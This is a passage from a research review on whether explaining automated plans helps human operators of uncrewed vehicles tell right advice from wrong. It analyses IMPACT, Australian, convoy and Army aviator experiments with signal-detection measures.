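The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The number d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well the operator distinguishes right advice from wrong, and is zero when the operator accepts both equally often. The number c is negative when the operator tends to accept advice and positive when the operator tends to reject it.

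Suppose software proposes 80 plans, 50 right and 30 wrong. One group of operators reviews them with Display A, and a similar group reviews them with Display B. The figures are invented and represent a typical operator in each group.

| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, out of 50 | 45 | 44 |
| Wrong plans accepted, out of 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Share of all plans accepted | 86% | 70% |
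| Correct decisions, out of 80 | 51 (64%) | 62 (78%) |
| H | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| d′ | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| c | −1.06 | −0.46 |

For Display A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.80) is 0.84, so d′ is 0.44. For Display B, z(0.88) is about 1.17 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.43 when calculated from unrounded z-scores. Rejecting a wrong plan counts as a correct decision, so the total for Display A is 45 + 6 = 51.

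Operators with Display A make only one more correct decision than the 50 they would make by accepting every plan without looking. They accept more advice than operators with Display B, which a manufacturer could present as evidence of trust, but this does not show that their trust is appropriate. With Display B, operators reject one more right plan and accept 12 fewer wrong ones. Display B is therefore better unless rejecting a right plan does more than 12 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

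The same formulas show how demanding a requirement is. An operator who leaves 90% of correct detours alone and overrules 80% of wrong ones has an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.20. This gives a d′ of 2.12, which is far above the d′ for either display.

Accuracy alone would not show the difference between the displays if the software were usually right. If 95% of the plans were right and H and F were unchanged, accuracy would be about 87% with either display, even though Display B's users would still catch three times as many of the wrong plans.

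### What the test scenarios need

These calculations require a definite right answer for each plan at the moment the operator decides, and a rule for advice that the operator ignores. Hartzler and colleagues left ignored recommendations out of their analysis, which was reasonable because nothing happened to the drones if the participant did not respond. Under management by exception, a plan goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, so a test team should count silence, or a veto that arrives too late, as acceptance.

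A high d′ does not show how the operator reached the right answer. An expert could ignore the display, work out every plan independently and still score well. The test team therefore needs to compare displays using similar operators, record how long the operators take and collect trust ratings.

*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends that the US Army combine several kinds of measure in this way and use realistic scenarios that include difficult and unusual cases. For the four search aircraft, one such case would be a ship whose radar resembles an air-defence radar and whose position is hidden because a data link has failed.

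Testers will also find it hard to include enough wrong plans while keeping them realistically rare. Thirty wrong plans are barely enough to measure F. If each column of the table had come from one operator, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ would run from roughly zero to 1.9. If only 2% of a system's plans are wrong, an operator would have to review about 1,500 plans to see 30 wrong ones.

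Experimenters usually save time by making the software wrong more often than it would be in real use, which teaches participants to expect errors and check for them. A supervisor whose system has worked well for months may be much less alert. Experimenters can partly remedy this by giving operators a long run of correct plans and then recording separately how they handle the first wrong one. Each operator provides only one such result, so this test needs many more participants.

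## Does explaining a recommended plan improve the supervisor's choice?

In most experiments on this question, scripted software proposes plans for uncrewed vehicles, and participants accept or reject them. The experimenters decide beforehand which plans will be wrong, then count the participants' errors. This setup is management by consent, unlike the case of Aircraft 3, which has already turned when the operator finds out. The experiments still show whether displaying the reasons for a plan changes the decision.

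### The IMPACT plan-comparison screen

The best-known experiments come from the IMPACT programme and use its base-defence mission. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Participants also received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered, and had to consider what their commander wanted.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three versions of the screen in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes them in detail. The basic version showed only the plan, such as which boat would search which sector. A fuller version added the reasons for Plan A in a text box and a "sprocket", a graphic with a wedge for each factor, such as speed or coverage.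 The fullest version also showed uncertainty by making doubtful wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Every participant completed eight missions with each version. In three of the eight, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Bhaskara gives most of the acceptance and rejection rates below. The rates for the basic version are calculated from the reported improvements, and the last column from the mix of five right plans and three wrong ones.

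| Information on the screen | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All plans judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People using the basic version did only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting every plan. Adding reasons made them better at both accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones. Adding uncertainty then barely changed the acceptance of right plans but raised the rejection of wrong ones by 14 percentage points. This makes sense, because a statement of uncertainty shows the operator where to look for a plan's weaknesses, which reasons in its favour do not.

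Neither workload nor response time rose. Participants trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest version than with the basic one. The software was wrong equally often with both, so the higher trust was no better matched to its overall reliability. Participants also rejected more of the wrong plans, which is better evidence that they relied on the software appropriately. However, each person saw only three wrong plans per version, so these averages are based on very few decisions each.

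Stowers and colleagues followed this up with a study of 53 students, using software that was right in five of eight cases. Every version of their screen gave reasons, including how heavily the software weighed time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. One version added how well each plan was predicted to do on those four measures. The fullest version also listed what information was missing and what the software assumed in its place, for example that a search would find the person quickly.

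According to Bhaskara, students accepted the fewest correct plans when shown only the reasons and the most when shown the fullest version, but the early publication did not say whether the difference was statistically significant. A later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), reports that a second base-defence experiment, apparently this one, confirmed the gain in correct decisions with no change in workload. The review seems to report slower responses in this experiment, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites it as evidence that transparency did not slow responses and that it raised trust.

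People did not necessarily like the version that helped them most. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports early tests of the redesigned screen in which performance rose when the screen showed uncertainty, but usability ratings seemed to fall. A design team that relied on users' opinions might have removed the uncertainty information from the screen.

A second follow-up compared critical and complimentary messages from the software and found no difference in performance. One null result cannot rule out a small effect, but it gives designers little reason to work on the messages' tone before settling their content.

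### Less checking, same accuracy

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and Australia's defence science agency have studied a simpler decision in more depth. Their participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from software that is usually right.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) gave one group more transparent advice than another and used a payment scheme to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money.

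When the risk was high, participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, though they reported more workload. Transparency did not make their decisions more accurate, but it led them to check less and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on risky decisions.

Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, which it was in their experiment, because participants saved money and time without losing accuracy. Less checking would be more worrying in a system whose explanations could repeat its mistakes. Suppose Aircraft 3's software explains that the aircraft has turned to avoid an air-defence radar, but the signal actually came from a ship. The explanation is clear but wrong, and an operator who reads it instead of checking with Aircraft 2's camera will not discover the mistake.

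### When the explanation contains the mistake

Later versions of the Australian task put this kind of mistake into the explanation. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. Each mission gives these three different weights. Symbols on the map show conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's scores.

In an invented mission, travel time counts for 80% and the other two qualities for 10% each. Vehicle 1 has a time score of 10 and Vehicle 2 has 12, where a lower score is better, and they are equal on everything else. Rain on Vehicle 1's route raises its true time score to 15, so Vehicle 2 is the right choice. If the software doesn't account for the rain, it will recommend Vehicle 1.

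The basic display shows the participant the advice and how the software weighed the three qualities. The explained display adds a bar graph of the software's scores, with a symbol above a bar for each condition it took into account. In this mission, Vehicle 1's bar would show 10, with no rain symbol above it. The participant can discover the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, but someone who looks only at the graph will see scores that seem to support the wrong vehicle.

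In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with each display. The software was right 75% of the time. The table gives the averages for the 64 students who were not told how confident the software was. Telling the other 67 made no overall difference.

| Measure | Basic display | Explained display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
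| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ (ability to tell right advice from wrong) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c (more negative means readier to accept) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Rated workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Rated trust, on a five-point scale | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In 100 missions, 75 with correct advice and 25 with wrong advice, these rates give about 82 correct decisions with the basic display and 86 or 87 with the display that explained the plan. Nearly all of the improvement comes from students accepting correct advice more often. They caught about 18 of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

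Before the experiment, the same students had practised without any advice and chosen the right vehicle 84% of the time. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions, but it suggests that advice without an explanation saved the students time and did not make them more accurate.

### How accuracy and agreement can rise together

The explained display made students better at telling right advice from wrong, but it also made them readier to agree. Both effects increased their acceptance of right advice, but they cancelled out for wrong advice, so students caught no more of it. If their readiness to agree had stayed at −0.23 while their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) rose from 1.79 to 2.18, the signal-detection formulas imply that they would have rejected about six percentage points more of the wrong advice.

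Some readiness to agree is sensible when the software is usually right. If all mistakes are equally serious and 75% of the advice is right, the value of c that gives the most correct decisions is

c = ln(25/75) / d′ = −1.10 / d′

This puts the best value at −0.61 for the basic display and −0.50 for the explained one. The students scored −0.23 and −0.40 respectively, so they were too reluctant to agree with the plans on either display, but the explanation brought them closer to the best value. If accepting a wrong plan does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, however, the best value is zero, and the explanation moved them further from it. A commander who mainly wants to prevent wrong launches therefore has less reason to favor the explained display than one who mainly wants to save time.

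In this experiment the students accepted no more wrong advice than before. However, Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which greater transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse overall at telling right advice from wrong.

One likely cause is effort. Reading the graph is quicker than checking it against the map, and most of the time it leads to the same answer. Experiments with the same kind of task support this account, though none of them proves it:

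- *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which participants knew beforehand how reliable the software would be. By Tatasciore and colleagues' account, transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high, perhaps because they then saw less need to study the explanation.
- In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy.
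- Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the extra information from the recommendation. Participants seemed to study the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one.

The reliability finding may also help explain why the IMPACT participants became much better at rejecting wrong plans and the Australian students did not. The IMPACT software was wrong in 37.5% of missions, against 25% in the 2024 Australian experiment, so its participants had more reason to look for mistakes. The information in Mercado and colleagues' explanations was also always accurate. A participant who knew what the commander wanted could notice what the software's reasoning had left out, whereas the Australian students had to find a mistake in the explanation itself. The two tasks differ in many other ways,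 so this comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that an acceptance test should include wrong explanations as well as wrong plans.

### Letting operators choose how much they see

If people skim explanations that are always on the screen, they might pay more attention to ones they ask for. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Each student completed 50 missions with the basic display, 50 with the explained display and 50 in which they could choose between the two. The software was right 80% of the time.

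In the first experiment, students previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before they chose a display. In the second, they began with the basic display and could press a button for the explanation at any time.

Students asked for the explanation in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it was free and appeared immediately. Of the 161 students, 33 never asked for it and 16 always did. They asked more often when a mission looked hard. The average difficulty rating was 5.5 out of 10 for missions in which they asked and 3.9 for those in which they didn't. Raising the money at stake made no significant difference.

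Being able to choose the display did not improve accuracy in either experiment. In the first, students accepted 88% of right advice with the basic display, 92% with the explained display and 91% when they could choose. Neither the explained display nor the choice led them to reject more of the wrong advice, and both made them more inclined to agree. They also reported a higher workload after missions in which they could choose, but there was no such difference in the second experiment.

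Students asked for explanations mostly in hard missions, where mistakes are more likely anyway, so the researchers could not fairly compare accuracy with and without the explanation. The results therefore do not show that students asked at the wrong times. But the choice of display depended on students noticing that they needed help, and a mission that looks easy but contains a hidden mistake gives them no sign that they do. Similarly, if the operator in the coastal search must open a panel to see why Aircraft 3 turned, a familiar-looking turn would give them little reason to open it.

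Surprisingly, explanations that were always on the screen did not significantly improve students' overall ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) in either experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore combined the results with those of their four earlier experiments on the same task. Across all six, the explained display improved d′, raised the acceptance of right advice, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and increased trust. It did not improve the rejection of wrong advice, and it made people more inclined to agree.

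### How consistent are the benefits?

The combined analysis is good evidence about one task that one research group designed. Reviews of the wider literature report less consistent results. In 2017 Bhaskara found only five relevant studies, which generally supported showing the software's reasoning, but their findings were mixed on whether more information than that helped or harmed. Results for trust were also inconsistent. For instance, showing uncertainty was associated with higher trust on the IMPACT screen, but adding it to the supply robot's display did not increase trust.

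Van de Merwe and colleagues searched papers published from 2000 to early 2021 and found 17 experiments, about half of them military. In six, people responded to proposals. Three of these six found that explanations improved decisions about which proposals to accept, and one found no effect. Explanations slowed responses in one experiment, sped them up in two and made no difference in another. None of the six found a change in workload.

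Even this count is open to dispute, because one of the three favourable experiments appears to be the 2021 study that Tatasciore and colleagues cite as evidence of worse decisions. Van de Merwe and colleagues also had to compare results informally, because many papers reported too few statistics to combine.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because when studies differ widely in their displays and tasks, the average can be too uncertain to distinguish from zero even if some of the displays work well. But given this result, a manufacturer cannot cite "transparency" in general as evidence that a particular screen will help.

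The largest gap in this evidence concerns situation awareness. Only one of the six proposal experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review measured it. That experiment, on planning missions for a helicopter crew and uncrewed aircraft, found better awareness as measured by SAGAT's questions but not by SART's self-ratings. The Australian experiments on accepting advice did not measure awareness of the wider situation. Explanations may therefore improve a choice between two plans without improving the supervisor's grasp of the battle, and most of these experiments could not have shown whether that happened.

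### Would experienced operators choose as the students did?

The main objection to this evidence is that students chose between scripted plans with little time pressure. In the 2024 experiment, they had up to 25 seconds per mission but took only about 11 or 12 to decide correctly. One of the two plans was always right. A real operator might have to reject both, change one or ask for a third, while also attending to other vehicles.

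Tatasciore and colleagues accept that their task is less complex than real vehicle management and that novices probably differ from experts in skill and motivation. They reply that studies of experts in more realistic simulations, in nuclear plant control, ship navigation and other fields, have generally found better performance with transparency.

The reply is only partly convincing, because most of those experts were monitoring or supervising automation, not choosing between plans. The nuclear experiments also had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested displays with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a power plant's controls. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, operators responded faster and reported less workload when the displays showed what automation was doing to individual components. When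 one automated agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities, operators did not benefit and detected fewer deviations.

In a more closely matched experiment, airline pilots working as ground operators judged software's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other airports. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that transparency led the pilots to verify the suggestions less. Loft and colleagues' participants also verified less, so professional experience evidently does not remove this effect.

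Testing novices may have hidden a benefit of explanations. In both 2025 experiments, the explained display had no advantage over the basic one among students who used them in the first block of missions. Students who used them in the last block accepted more correct advice with the explained display, and in the second experiment it also helped them tell correct advice from incorrect. People may need practice to learn where an explanation is useful, and trained operators would have had far more practice than a student gets in two and a half hours.

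Tatasciore and Loft varied time pressure in the vehicle-selection task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. According to the group's later papers, transparency still helped people tell right advice from wrong, but it did not prevent the harm from time pressure. A hurried supervisor would thus be better off with the explanation than without it, but would still make more mistakes than one with time to think.

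Neither the objection nor the reply addresses the difference in feedback. The Australian software showed students after every mission whether its advice and their decision had been right, so they could learn within an hour how often it failed and in what ways. An operator who approves a detour for Aircraft 3 may never learn whether the radar was real. Without that feedback, a convincing explanation could keep the operator's trust high long after the receiver starts making mistakes.

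## What does added information do when the supervisor has other tasks?

The students in the Australian experiments could read an explanation without neglecting anything else, but the operator of the four search aircraft may have to read why Aircraft 3 turned while an engine warning flashes for Aircraft 1 and headquarters calls on the radio. Reading the explanation could then improve one decision but harm the mission overall, because it takes time from the other tasks.

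Three US Army studies address parts of this problem. In one, students only had to watch a vehicle. In another, students chose routes for a convoy while looking out for threats. In the third, Army aviators handled four cockpit tasks at once. The studies reach different conclusions about added information, and some of the scores in the aviator study contradict its conclusions.

### Information that nobody used

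Operators may ignore added information even when they have nothing else to do. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested an early display for the Autonomous Squad Member, the Army's supply robot for infantry. Three groups of 15 students watched an icon of a simulated robot follow a fixed path across a map. They could not intervene.

All three groups saw the current state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications, each coloured green, yellow or red. The second group also saw map zones for shelling, radio jamming and difficult terrain, which explained changes in that state. For the third group, the experimenters added an icon showing the robot's predicted state at the end of the route and made uncertain zones more transparent.

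The students answered each of eight questions about the robot 18 times. On the four questions in the main comparison, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% correct. A combined test found a significant difference among the three groups, but no pairwise comparison was significant. The map zones helped students say why the robot had lost a resource. The second group answered that question correctly 86% of the time and the first group 31%, but the first group could not see the answer.

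Trust, measured on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 77, rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the second group and fell slightly in the other two. The difference in how trust changed was just significant, but again no two groups differed significantly, and another before-and-after questionnaire showed no effect. The students never had to rely on the robot, so the experiment also could not show whether it deserved more trust. Rated workload was similar in all three groups.

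When Boyce and colleagues asked the third group which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students named the icon for the robot's current state and none named the icon for its predicted state. The students had little reason to use the prediction, because they made no decisions about the robot and most of the questions were about the present or the past. An operator who had to decide whether to send the robot down a different path might have valued it more.

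### Why one reason helped and its age did not

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave participants a decision to make alongside other tasks. Each of the two experiments had 60 participants, mostly students, who led a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and an uncrewed aircraft. They watched camera views for threats, read messages from their commander and answered questions about the situation. A message from the commander or the software arrived about every 30 seconds.

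Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions. The experimenters designed 12 of the suggestions to be right and six to be wrong. A suggestion was typically wrong because the commander had reported that a hazard was gone, so participants had to remember the relevant message while doing their other tasks.

Each participant saw one of three versions of the advice. The shortest gave only the recommended new route. A longer version added the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the longest also gave the age of the report supporting that reason, such as one hour.

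In the first experiment, participants had information only about hazards on their current route. In the second, the map also showed hazards on the suggested route, and the software's reasons covered both routes, with each hazard rated high, medium or low in importance. The table gives the averages for groups of 20.

| Experiment and measure | Advice only | Advice and reasons | Advice, reasons and age |
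|---|---|---|---|
| First: wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First: right advice rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| First: correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Second: wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second: right advice rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Second: correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

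Wright and colleagues treated accepting wrong advice as a sign of complacency. In their first experiment, participants accepted wrong advice least often when it came with a reason alone. Adding the report's age undid most of that benefit, and both differences were statistically significant. For total correct decisions, the gain from adding a reason narrowly missed significance, and the loss from adding the age was not close to significant.

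Giving a reason made participants better at telling right advice from wrong (d′) and less ready to accept advice (c, where more negative means readier), but adding the age of the report removed much of both effects. In signal-detection measures calculated from the group averages, d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.2 with a reason, then fell to 1.7 when the age was added. The corresponding values of c were −0.79, −0.23 and −0.69.

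The age probably did harm because participants did not know how to use it. Given a reason such as "possible roadside bomb", they knew which of the commander's messages to recall. But they could not tell from an age of one hour whether the bomb was still there, unless they also remembered when the commander had last mentioned it. Wright and colleagues also think that the age created ambiguity and that participants dealt with it by deferring to the software.

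The group that saw only a reason used the software best but gave it the lowest trust rating, 54.4 out of 84. The group without reasons gave it 58.6, and the group that saw both a reason and the age gave it 61.6. Only the difference between the two groups that saw reasons was significant. A manufacturer that chose the display with the highest trust rating would have picked one whose users accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as those who saw only a reason.

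### More knowledge, less acceptance

In the second experiment, none of the differences in accepting or rejecting advice was significant. The differences between the two experiments were larger. When the software gave no reasons, participants who could see hazards on both routes accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestion ("misuse" in Parasuraman and Riley's terms), compared with 3.25 for those who could see only one route. They seemed less complacent, but they also rejected an average of 3.75 right suggestions ("disuse"), compared with 0.85, and made slightly fewer correct decisions overall.

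The instructions may explain part of this. In the first experiment, the experimenters told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the current one, which gave them little reason to refuse it. In the second, participants could see dangers on the suggested route and had to weigh them against those on the current one.

The longer explanations may also have been less useful for directing attention. A single reason draws attention to one fact, whereas a list of every hazard on two routes mostly repeats the map. People who scored low on a complacency questionnaire rejected more of the wrong advice than high scorers when the software gave reasons, but not when it gave none. A test team that averaged over both groups would miss that difference.

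Added information did not clearly harm the other tasks. In the first experiment, participants found about 45 threats in every condition, and those who saw a reason raised fewer false alarms than those who saw only the advice (16 versus 21). In the second, the group with the fullest text found 40 threats, compared with 48 for the group without ages, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Workload ratings did not differ significantly in either experiment.

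However, participants could read the explanation without missing a threat on the cameras. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and once they did, the simulation paused until they had decided. The experiments therefore test how extra text affects people whose memory and attention are already busy, but they provide little evidence about how much reading it interferes with other tasks while events continue.

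### Twenty-four Army aviators

In the cockpit study, the simulation kept running while participants read, and froze only when they were asked questions. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report dated November 2025, describes a test of 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, pressing a button during the five seconds that a warning light stayed on, retuning radios when they heard their call sign, and pumping fuel between tanks.

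Automation could take over any of the tasks. Software estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks under way, using a model instead of measurements of the pilot. When the estimate rose above a limit, the software automated the task where that would help most, and when the estimate fell below another limit, it returned a task to the pilot. The software actually used these rules to hand off tasks, but the experimenters partly staged the automation's performance by setting it to score about 80% on each task (85% on the joystick task), slightly better than a novice.

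Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two kinds of handoff. The "opaque" display showed only a switch for each task. The "transparent" display added a panel with a graph of the estimated workload, the limits that triggered a handoff, and some control over how the software decided. In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. This resembles management by consent. In a forced handoff, the software took or returned a task and the pilot could not stop it, which goes further than management by exception.

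Vogl and colleagues combined several measures into one score each for workload, awareness and trust. They report effect sizes as η² (eta squared), which ranges from 0 to 1 and here is roughly the share of variation that a design feature explains, after excluding variation explained by the other features.

| Combined score | Transparent display | Voluntary handoff | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
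| Workload | Higher (0.35) | No significant effect (0.07) | Significant (0.29) |
| Situation awareness | Lower (0.29) | Higher (0.58) | Significant (0.24) |
| Trust | No significant effect (0.11) | Higher (0.34) | Not significant (0.10) |

They concluded that the transparent display raised workload and harmed multitasking, while the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection. They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation. This would be an important warning for designers who base displays on the SAT model, since the participants were experienced pilots who were busy with other tasks.

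### Where the scores contradict the conclusions

The averages for the separate measures follow a different pattern. In the table below, higher is better for every score except workload and gaze. The awareness scores come from SAGAT questions and range from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
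| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light task | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze at the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
| Rated trust in performance, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

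On average, pilots multitasked more efficiently and did better on the warning-light task with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless offer these differences as their strongest evidence that the display has a drawback, citing a large effect on multitasking efficiency (0.92) and a smaller one on the warning-light task (0.46). Rated workload was almost the same with both displays.

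The likely cause is a reversed sign. Before the analysis, the researchers made the performance scores negative so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The opaque display has the higher number for multitasking, which should count as worse, but the researchers describe it as better. Unless the table is wrong, their main finding about workload is backwards.

The scores also don't support Vogl and colleagues' claim about projection. The display had a large effect on projection (0.62), but pilots scored higher with the transparent display, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.29 for the opaque one. Elsewhere in their report, Vogl and colleagues say that transparency supports projection. The scores do support their claim about comprehension, which averaged 0.78 with the opaque display and 0.70 with the transparent one, an effect of 0.35.

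A gain in projection on this test may matter little in flight. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. A moving graph could help a pilot judge how much time has passed without helping the pilot foresee anything that matters to a mission.

### How the display and the handoff interacted

The panel and the type of handoff interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. Adding the panel lowered comprehension by 0.13 when handoffs were forced, but by only 0.03 when they were voluntary and pilots made each change themselves. Comprehension was lowest among pilots who had to work out what the software had just done and also had an extra panel to look at.

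The panel improved projection under both schemes, but much more when handoffs were forced (a gain of 0.51) than when they were voluntary (0.18). This may be because a pilot who cannot refuse a handoff has more reason to watch the graph for the next one. The workload interaction is harder to interpret because it appeared in the combined score but not in any separate measure once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests.

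Voluntary handoff had the clearest benefit in the study. It raised average comprehension from 0.64 to 0.84 (effect size 0.63) and the radio score from 44 to 69 (effect size 0.65). Part of the comprehension gain may have come from a question about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, since a pilot who had pressed the switches would remember this more easily. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handoff, perhaps because deciding on each suggestion took attention away from the tasks.

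The finding on trust rests mainly on where pilots looked. While the fuel task was automated, pilots spent an average of 26% of their gaze on it with forced handoffs and 13% with voluntary ones. Vogl and colleagues interpreted less looking as more trust. Gaze was the only separate measure of trust on which the kind of handoff had a significant effect, and pilots' ratings of trust hardly changed.

Less looking does not show that trust was better calibrated. The automation scored only about 80%, so it was reasonable for a pilot to check it often. A pilot who had not chosen to give up the fuel task might also look at it to see who was in charge. The study could not show whether trust fell when it should have, because the experimenters kept the automation's quality constant.

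If the table is right, the results favour the transparent display with voluntary handoffs. It had the best multitasking and radio scores and the lowest rated workload, and its comprehension score was only slightly below the best. The experiment tested 24 pilots in ten-minute sessions, so these results are a reason to repeat it before adopting either recommendation.

### Why the results differ

If the signs are corrected, the studies conflict much less, because none of them then shows that added information clearly raised workload. Some drawbacks still need explaining: participants accepted more wrong advice when shown the age of a report, comprehension was poorer with the aviators' panel, and students ignored a prediction.

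Screen clutter explains little of this. The largest loss in performance came from adding a few characters giving a report's age, whereas clutter should do the most harm when designers add a whole panel. The aviators' panel did draw their eyes away from the joystick task. They looked back at the task about 2.9 times on average with the panel and 3.6 times without it (an effect of 0.32), but their joystick scores were the same with both displays.

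Reading time could plausibly explain why added information would interfere with other tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. A pilot who reads a panel for two seconds as a warning light comes on has three seconds left to respond, yet the warning-light scores did not get worse. In the convoy experiments, the longer explanations added less than two seconds to a decision, and the age of the report was most clearly harmful in the experiment with the shorter messages. Neither result rules out the possibility that longer texts interfere with other tasks. Reading four lines about Aircraft 3 would take longer than glancing at a graph, and the helicopters would keep moving in the meantime.

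More of the findings fit the idea that the effect of added information depends on its relevance to the decision. Giving people a single reason helped them recall the message that settled the question, but giving them an age without a rule for using it made them defer to the software. The students ignored a prediction that they did not need for any decision. The panel reduced the aviators' comprehension mainly when they could not act on what it showed. The projection scores fit this explanation less well because they rose most in that same condition.

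The four tasks in the cockpit simulator have little to do with each other, and the automation never proposes a plan that could be wrong. The main purpose of explaining a route or a detour is to help people catch mistakes in the software's reasoning, and the simulator can't test whether a display does this. The results apply more directly to a pilot sharing cockpit tasks with automation than to an operator supervising four aircraft.

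Finally, the studies use "transparent" to mean different things. The convoy display showed the software's reason for a recommendation, while the robot's display showed the vehicle's predicted state and the hazards around it. For the aviators, transparency meant mostly an estimate of their own workload, along with some control over the software, so that study cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of control. Its results also don't show what would happen if a pilot saw why an uncrewed aircraft had changed course.

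### Showing detail on demand

Vogl and colleagues recommend keeping explanations off the screen during demanding phases of flight and letting pilots call them up when needed. They also suggest using explanations in training and quieter phases. The advice is sensible if a constant display diverts attention, but the study did not test it. The panel was either visible for the whole session or absent, and pilots could not open or close it.

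The closest test is two 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which the option to ask for an explanation did not make students more accurate. Those students had no competing tasks. A busy supervisor has less time to ask and is less likely to notice a reason to ask.

Hiding explanations during the busiest phases also removes them when mistakes can be most serious. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado would have had to doubt the software's classification before they thought to open a panel about it.

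A compromise would be to keep a short reason in view and put the rest behind a button. For Aircraft 3, the map could show "Avoiding radar" beside the aircraft, with the signal strength and the rejected alternatives one tap away. The first convoy experiment gives this some support, since a single reason cut the acceptance of wrong advice by about two-thirds. Software could also show how a report's age bears on the decision, for example by displaying "Radar report is older than the strike on that radar" instead of "Radar report: 4 hours old".

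If the display shows urgent conflicts, such as the one with the helicopters, without a request, someone has to define what counts as urgent. A definition that is too broad would bring back the problem of false alarms.

A fair test would add a third display to the aviators' experiment, with a panel that aviators could open while the other tasks continued. The experimenters would also need to make the automation fail at known moments. They could then measure how long aviators took to open the panel after a failure, how often they did not open it at all, and how well they did the other tasks while reading it.

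## Does showing the system's confidence keep trust appropriate?

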